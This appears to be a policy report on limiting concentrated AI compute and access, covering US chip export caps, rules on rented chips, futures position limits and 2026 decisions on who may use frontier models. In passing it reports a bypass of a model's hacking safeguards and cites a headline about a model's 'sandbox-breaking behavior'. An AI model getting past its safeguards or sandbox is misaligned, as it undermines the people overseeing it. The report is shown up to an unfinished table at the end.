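Even a fair price may leave most of the compute with one buyer. Suppose a seller has 1,000 racks of AI chips. One developer has $900 million to spend, ten universities have $10 million each, and every buyer spends its whole budget. If the price settles where every rack is sold, each rack sells for $1 million and the developer gets 900 of them.

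| Rule | Developer's racks | Universities' racks | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer gets a 10% discount | 909 | 91 | $1 billion |
| Same price for everyone | 900 | 100 | $1 billion |
| Same price, fixed at $500,000, with every order cut in proportion | 900 | 100 | $500 million |
| Same price, and no buyer may have more than 400 racks | 400 | 600 | $167 million |

Abolishing the discount gives each university about one more rack. Halving the price doesn't help them, because the developer can then order twice as much too. Only the cap spreads the racks widely, but the seller has to lower its price until the universities can afford the other 600. Its revenue falls by five sixths, and it might never have built the racks if it had expected that. The seller would lose much less if the developer had several strong competitors that were below the cap and already wanted the same compute.

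## Caps and priority rules applied to AI chips and compute

The United States has set several numerical limits on sales of AI chips to foreign buyers, but no American rule limits how much compute a company may buy domestically. The officials who wrote the foreign limits had to decide which chips to count, whom to treat as a single buyer, and how to handle rented machines. A cap on large domestic buyers would require the same decisions.

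### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the commercial aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

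The interim final rule on AI diffusion treated buyers by nationality. Those in eighteen allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy AI chips almost freely. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries between these two groups, and the rule set quotas for them.

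BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The table gives the main limits from the rule's text, as copied in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), with approximate equivalents in H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
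| One country, total for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave the US security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

BIS would normally have approved licences until a country had used up its allocation, and refused them afterwards. Small orders needed no licence, so they did not count towards the allocation. Thirty unrelated companies that each bought 1,700 H100s could have imported more chips in one year than the country's three-year allocation. To prevent a single company from splitting its orders, BIS added up everything that the company's ultimate parent received from all exporters.

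Large data centre owners could apply for a separate approval, and chips covered by it did not count towards the country's allocation either. The broadest approval allowed a company from the United States or an allied country to put up to 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and its allies, with no more than 7% in any one such country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

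These percentages applied to the company's own holdings, so larger companies could have placed more chips in each country. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have put 350,000 of them in Brazil, seven times Brazil's ordinary allocation. A cloud company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. The rule would have spread compute more evenly among countries than among companies, and many countries would have come to depend on a few American cloud companies. The country allocations also would not have stopped one local company from taking all 50,000 chips allotted to its country.

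Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived" and cited its possible effects on American chipmakers and innovation, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. A dashboard on BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was meant to show how much of its allocation each country had used, but BIS last updated it on 15 January 2025, so it doesn't show how the caps would have worked.

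The replacement took 18 months. In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other government departments a draft scheme with requirements based on order size. Buyers of medium-sized orders would have had to accept inspections by American officials. The department soon withdrew the draft, and an official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

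### Half of American sales

China had no quota under the Diffusion Rule because BIS expected to refuse nearly all sales of advanced chips there. Since January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed officials to review applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for TPP, which, like the H100-equivalent, does not measure memory.

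For each product, exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP) from the product's launch to the date of the application. If American customers have received a million H200s for use in the United States, up to 500,000 may go to China and Macau. A seller can't avoid the limit by designing a chip only for China, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero.

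The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times, and will not take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for American users. If factories are full, the second promise is hard to make honestly, because a wafer used for an H200 could usually have been used for other chips. An exporter selling unsold stock would not have this problem.

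These conditions protect American customers as a group but do not limit what any one American or Chinese company may buy. A single Chinese company could legally buy the entire 500,000 if officials approved. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year. Most would probably come from a few sellers, which makes them easier to check than thousands of rental contracts.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before export. Foundries in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the chips have to enter the United States first. A proclamation issued the day before the rule took effect puts a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers, according to Mondaq. The government therefore earns money from each sale it approves, which gives it a reason to approve more.

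### The GAIN AI Act

Several senators wanted a law that put American customers first. In September 2025, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed the U.S. Senate's first version of the GAIN AI Act as an amendment. According to the amendment, Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while exports took up factory capacity. Besides respecting the right of first refusal and the condition on prices and terms, an exporter would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and that it did not expect the export to create one or reduce production for Americans.

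BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification. The main texts differ in ways that matter to a buyer.

| | First Senate amendment | Separate Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quantity in the notice | Required | Seller may keep prices and contract terms secret | Left to later regulations |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 business days | 15 days |
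| Terms an American buyer must accept | Those of the foreign sale | Not specified | Those on which the seller offers the chips |
| What counts as a backlog | Not defined | A documented order that the seller can't fill within normal delivery times | The same |
| Easier exports for "trusted" American companies | No | Yes, if most of their compute stays in the US | Yes, on the same condition |

Under the U.S. Senate's separate bill, an American university might have learned that chips were for sale but not their price, and the bill did not specify whether the university had to match the Chinese buyer's offer. The House bill, which John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in October 2025, was clearer about terms but left the content of the notice to BIS. It also dropped the Senate bill's preference for trusted companies that buy chips from factories helping to revive American manufacturing.

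The backlog clause would probably have restricted exports more than the right of first refusal. Nvidia could have offered a batch of chips to American buyers, found no takers and still had to cancel the export because another customer was waiting for a comparable chip. A large American company could also have ordered more than it needed to keep chips from a Chinese competitor. Both bills tried to prevent this by counting only documented orders and by requiring anyone who exercised the right of first refusal to take real steps towards the purchase within 15 business days. The clause's effect would then have depended on what counted as a normal delivery time, because if every customer waited eight months, that wait would be normal and there would be no backlog.

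The GAIN AI Act would have let Nvidia charge any price as long as foreign buyers did not get a better one, so Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) goes too far in calling it a government-imposed price control. This condition could still have ended some sales. Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips in the United States at $30,000 each, and Chinese customers, who can buy from Huawei instead, would pay only $25,000 each for 100,000. The Chinese sale would bring in $2.5 billion, but offering Americans the same price would cost Nvidia $5 billion, so it would give up the sale.

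Warren said the act would keep small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would not have kept them from waiting behind large American companies. Microsoft supported the act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). As a very large American buyer, it had a good deal to gain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the act, and in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* it compares advanced chips to the jet engine of the American AI industry.

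Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the GAIN AI Act would restrict competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration feared the act would harm its plan to sell American chips in large numbers worldwide and its recent agreements with China.

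Whether Nvidia was right depends on what was delaying American customers. If factory capacity or memory was short, each chip for China could mean one fewer for an American customer. Stopping exports would not have helped customers who were waiting for electricity or unfinished data centres. SemiAnalysis found shortages of both kinds in early 2026, which doesn't fully support either side.

The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version omitted it. In December, negotiators left it out of the final bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and members of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Six weeks later, BIS put promises about American supply into the H200 rule. These promises resemble the act's backlog clause but leave out the public notice,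 the right of first refusal and the condition on prices.

In 2026 Senator Jim Banks turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write existing limits on exports to adversaries into law. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced in July that he had secured its inclusion in the Senate's next defence bill. By October, the same bill contained two related measures, including one that would require exported chips to report their location, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). These measures are mainly meant to keep chips from China, and shorter waits for American customers would be at most a side effect.

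### Lost sales and delays

The best evidence on lost sales comes from a licence requirement without a quota. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That October, Huang said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of export applications of all kinds. Any authority that approves large domestic sales would need enough staff to avoid similar delays.

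The 50% limit on the H200 may never have mattered much, because a quota has no effect when buyers want less than it allows. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, quoted Sacks as saying that China was rejecting the chip. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Opponents of export limits say the limits speed up China's replacement of American chips. BIS (2026) made a similar argument when it relaxed the rule, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. How far China could replace American chips is less clear. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if all of them had been as fast as an H100, they would have provided about 1% of the world's AI compute. China could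 refuse the H200 for political reasons long before its own factories could make enough chips to replace it.

American buyers can also switch suppliers. A developer that reaches its cap on Nvidia chips can buy from AMD or rent Google's TPUs. A domestic cap would therefore have to cover every kind of AI chip. The H200 rule does not, because it calculates the 50% separately for each product.

### Smuggled and rented chips

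Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is 26 times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country. If the count of such a country's chips had errors that large, officials could not tell whether it had kept to its quota.

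For Chinese companies, renting advanced American chips abroad was easier than smuggling them into China and, for several years, apparently legal. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of these chips, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A domestic cap on chip ownership would fail in the same way, because buyers could rent computing time on chips they didn't own.

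BIS restricted such rentals in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A licence is also required if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

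The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres, 14,000 in all, without any centre crossing the threshold. Training one large model across 20 sites would be slow and awkward, but serving customers from them would be fairly easy. A domestic cap would need to apply to each customer's total rentals across all providers, so every cloud company would have to report to the same authority.

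BIS may also have gone further than the law allows. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023, which surprised many companies. BIS (2026) attributes the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing it. If Congress enacts a domestic cap, it could avoid such a dispute by stating that the cap covers rented compute.

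The November rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's quotas. It also removed the small-order exception and the special approvals for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As of December 2026, no country has a numerical allocation. The 50% limit on chips like the H200 appears to still be in force, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the provisions the new rule changed. The 12 million TPP threshold is also in force, but it only determines who needs a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

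### Position limits and compute futures

Futures markets have much older limits on large holdings. A trader who holds enough futures contracts can try to corner the market by demanding delivery of more of the good than sellers can find. In 1979 the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt bought huge quantities of silver and silver futures. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of that year to about $50 in January 1980, then collapsed after the exchanges restricted the brothers' trading.

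A position limit caps the number of contracts one trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sets limits for 25 agricultural, metal and energy contracts, and exchanges set them for most other goods under its supervision. In the last weeks before delivery, the usual ceiling is 25% of deliverable supply, the amount sellers could realistically deliver under the contract. If an owner holds 10% or more of a company, the CFTC generally counts their contracts together unless the two trade independently. This 10% threshold is far stricter than the majority test proposed for Iceland's fishing companies, and if applied to compute, it could cover cloud companies' stakes in AI developers.

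In August 2026 the CFTC asked for public comment on derivatives based on the price of compute. Its concerns included dominant participants and the difficulty of estimating deliverable supply. Both concerns apply to compute because a few companies own most of it, much of the rest is on long leases, and unused chip time cannot be stored.

Suppose a country has 400,000 H100s, but 380,000 are on long leases. The deliverable supply is the other 20,000, and a limit of 25% of that supply lets one trader hold contracts on 5,000. An exchange that counted every chip would set the limit at 100,000, which is five times the number available to rent.

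Holding a large position can make manipulation profitable. If contracts pay out based on a published index of chip rents, a trader could try to raise the index by renting 5,000 chips for a month at $1 an hour above the going rate, at an extra cost of $3.6 million. If this raised the index by 10 cents an hour, a trader with contracts on 100,000 chips would gain $7.2 million, but one with contracts on 5,000 would gain only $360,000 and lose money overall.

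Position limits on compute futures would protect other traders and anyone whose chip rent depends on the index, but they would hardly limit how much compute a large developer could get. The limits apply to futures contracts, not to the chips themselves. Companies that use futures to hedge a real business need can usually get an exemption, and a developer that rents 100,000 chips has such a need. A cap meant to restrain the biggest users of compute would have to deny them that exemption.

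### Counting compute at home

The chip rules above all limit how much may go to foreigners. The November 2026 rule exempts most purchases by American companies in five of the countries where it newly requires licences. These rules don't show whether a cap would disperse power within the United States, because no American company has ever had to stop buying. Anyone drafting such a cap could still reuse some of their tested wording and learn from some of their problems.

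The Diffusion Rule's percentages were easier to check than a cap on market share would be. Officials could have confirmed that a company kept no more than 7% of its compute in Brazil from the company's own records, which it would have had to submit twice a year for each data centre. To confirm that it held no more than 15% of the world's compute, they would also need to know how much everyone else held, which even Epoch AI can only estimate.

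A domestic cap could avoid this by limiting buyers to an absolute amount of compute that rises on a published schedule. The Diffusion Rule raised the limit for an approved company in one country eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, close to the ninefold growth in the world's compute if it tripled every year. But the ordinary country allocation stayed at 50,000 H100s for all three years. If the world's compute tripled every year, that allocation would have fallen from 0.25% of the total at the end of 2025 to less than 0.03% two years later. If growth slowed, a limit that kept rising on schedule would soon stop restricting anyone.

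Enforcement should be easier at home in one respect. Nvidia and a few other companies sell nearly all AI chips, and an American court can order an American buyer to hand over its records, which BIS cannot easily do in Malaysia. But a domestic buyer has more ways to influence the rule. Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act despite bipartisan support in the Senate. Nvidia would also oppose a cap on the largest American buyers, and so would its biggest customers, including Microsoft, which had supported the act.

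## Government and company decisions on who may use frontier models

The Commerce Department has also restricted the use of AI models. In June 2026 a letter from the department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer on the same day. This was one of several decisions that year by Anthropic or the Trump administration about who could use the most capable models. For most of these decisions, no statute set out how to choose.

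### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not put it on general sale. The company gave it to about 50 organisations to use in making their software safer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic described the others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software.

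The lack of an invitation, rather than price, probably kept everyone else out. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 participants. At ten tokens a line, reading a million-line program once would cost $250. A proper search requires reading the code many times, but a hundred readings would cost $25,000, plus the charge for the model's output. A hospital group could perhaps have paid that, but it had no invitation, so a fair-price condition would not have helped it.

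Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 more organisations. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Officials worried about the security risks of a model with such hacking abilities. Some, including the AI adviser David Sacks, also thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and feared that more users would leave less of it for the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, was already using the model.

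An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. That is hard to reconcile with the tight usage limits Anthropic imposed on its paying customers until May, although 70 organisations checking their code would probably need much less capacity than all those customers.

A private customer worried about its share would have had to offer Anthropic more money or a longer contract, whereas the White House could just object to the other customers. The Decoder mentions no law that gave the White House a veto, but Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reason to avoid another dispute.

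On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criteria in general terms: a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group spanned more than 15 countries and included industries such as power, water and healthcare. Every member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

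By that standard, a town's water company or a regional hospital had little chance of getting access to Mythos. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had it in June.

### The case for a head start

The argument for a restricted release is that the same model helps attackers and defenders, but attackers can act faster. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it at once, while the software's maker has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, and get customers to install it. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers will often exploit flaws before customers have installed the repairs. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had limited time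 to prepare.

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which had previously taken a larger team months. These results are good evidence that the model finds flaws quickly, but weaker evidence that people are safer, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 129,000 flaws had been repaired.

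Anthropic regards checking and repairing software flaws as the bottleneck. That is a reason to limit access to a small group for a while, since a thousand more organisations searching the same software would mostly add to the backlog of repairs. It is also a reason to give access to the people who do the repairs, many of whom maintain free software as volunteers.

When early users of Mythos fix a browser, a hospital without access to the model also gets the safer browser, but nobody fixes the appointment system that a local firm wrote for the hospital years ago. The early users may also get ahead of their competitors, which is the basis of Singh's antitrust argument against Glasswing.

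*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that concern about the newest models could distract from basic protections, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Withholding the best model therefore does not prevent such attacks, and organisations outside Glasswing still had to defend themselves against people who used ordinary models well.

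### The June order and the licence letters

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

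The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's criteria tended to leave out organisations like these.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines. The order rejects that idea and does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Mondaq expected that taking part might become nearly compulsory anyway, because a company that declined would risk damaging its reputation and drawing closer scrutiny from national security officials. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

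Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had safeguards against hacking requests. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

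Anthropic set out its objections in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. From what officials had said, Anthropic understood that the technique at issue consisted of asking Fable 5 to read certain code and repair its flaws. The flaws found this way were minor, and other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process established by law.

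Lutnick's letter did not contain enough evidence for outsiders to judge who was right, but officials had some reason to worry. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no competitor that did. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions could now use the model (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process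 that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for its future models. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Customers got Fable 5 back after nearly three weeks. Some European lawmakers called the American government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

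### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier rules had covered model weights. Mayer Brown notes that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and that the letter did not specify what that was.

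Treating remote access as an export was an even larger change. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and API users receive only a model's answers. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, so the letter raised the same doubt about BIS's authority as the later rule on rented chips did.

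Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. But a regulation written for countries such as China and Russia is a weak basis for a rule that covered every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the requirement. A court might now decide that the withdrawal ended the dispute, although Lutnick has threatened to reimpose the requirement.

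The letter also affected many companies that did no hacking research. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models and to check whether any foreign employee could use it. Companies with only American staff also lost access.

### The government as a concentrated buyer

The American government is also an Anthropic customer, and in early 2026 the two had a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude in classified settings. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance inside the United States and in autonomous weapons, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* (2026).

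The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally applied to foreign adversaries. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) dates the designation to March, while Piracy Monitor dates it to February. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's products over six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May.

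Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's chief executive should not have "sole decision-making over what we do". Anthropic had no veto over military decisions, because the Pentagon could buy from other developers and did. Such a veto would be a worrying form of private power, because company heads, unlike governments, don't answer to voters for how a country fights. Hegseth's argument would be much stronger if only one company had a model that the country needed for its defence.

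When the Pentagon disliked a seller's terms, it went beyond walking away and put an official label on the company, which no private customer could do. RUSI argues that a company with this label has little power to refuse later government requests for "voluntary" early access to its models. In 2026 the government bought Anthropic's models, decided whether foreigners could use them and helped choose the other early users. It could regulate its own supplier, whereas limits on concentrated buyers are usually aimed at large companies.

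The government's own need for the technology restrained it. Axios reports that agencies were testing Mythos while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. The contract's terms become policy for the whole administration, and other agencies then look for exceptions.

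In June, after a G7 summit, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI. By the start of December, approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on a government cloud run by Amazon, so the phase-out, whatever its status, had not ended all government use.

### What has applied since August

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework that the June order had called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies at the White House but didn't publish it. Uninvited companies and allied governments did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House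 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People who attended the briefings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Open models are exempt. Officials from several agencies review each covered model for up to 30 days. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments would qualify.

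During the review, the developer's own employees have only limited access to the model, and detailed logs record who uses it. These measures partly address the worry, central to the coup scenarios, that a few insiders might have sole use of a new model. But they also mean that officials may have better access to the model than anyone else for up to a month.

Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Nolan also quotes critics who otherwise disagree on most things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, objects that only technology companies know the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's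 policy.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that the government may ask trusted partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation. A company might accept those terms mainly to get the model before its competitors.

The companies' later agreement with the White House does not settle who may buy access to their models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord on safety policies, audits and internal controls. They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could find a model well protected without checking whether the developer had refused access to a hospital that needed it.

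Anthropic has loosened its rules on who may use its models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the rules as of November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it passes risky requests about hacking and most biology research to older models. Organisations that need the full abilities can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

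Business customers outside those programmes can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that checks code for flaws. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic can serve many more of them without vetting each one for unrestricted use. Claude Security suits a company that wants to repair its own software, but not a researcher who needs to test how an attack works.

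### Three bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
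|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Rule before release | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards | The model must meet government standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes, Maloy |

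The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, and it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Fable 5 was released, recalled and released again in about three weeks.

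An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have required public consultation on its detailed rules, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question what it does.

A regulator can decide whether a model is safe enough to release to all customers, or whether a particular hospital, bank or ministry may have it. Hashim and colleagues describe bills that cover the first decision and mention no rules for choosing customers. Under such a law, a developer with an approved model could sell all its capacity to three banks, and a small security company that it turned away would have no remedy.

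The two kinds of approval can be combined. A regulator might find a model too dangerous for the public but useful to experts, and approve it on condition that the developer sells only to vetted users. Someone must then vet those users, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. A law that allows such conditions would need the same published criteria, deadlines and appeals as any other approval requirement.

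Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill will probably need Trump's signature. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

### Who gained access, and on what criteria

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Effect on access | Public criteria |
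|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | First release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations got it | General description |
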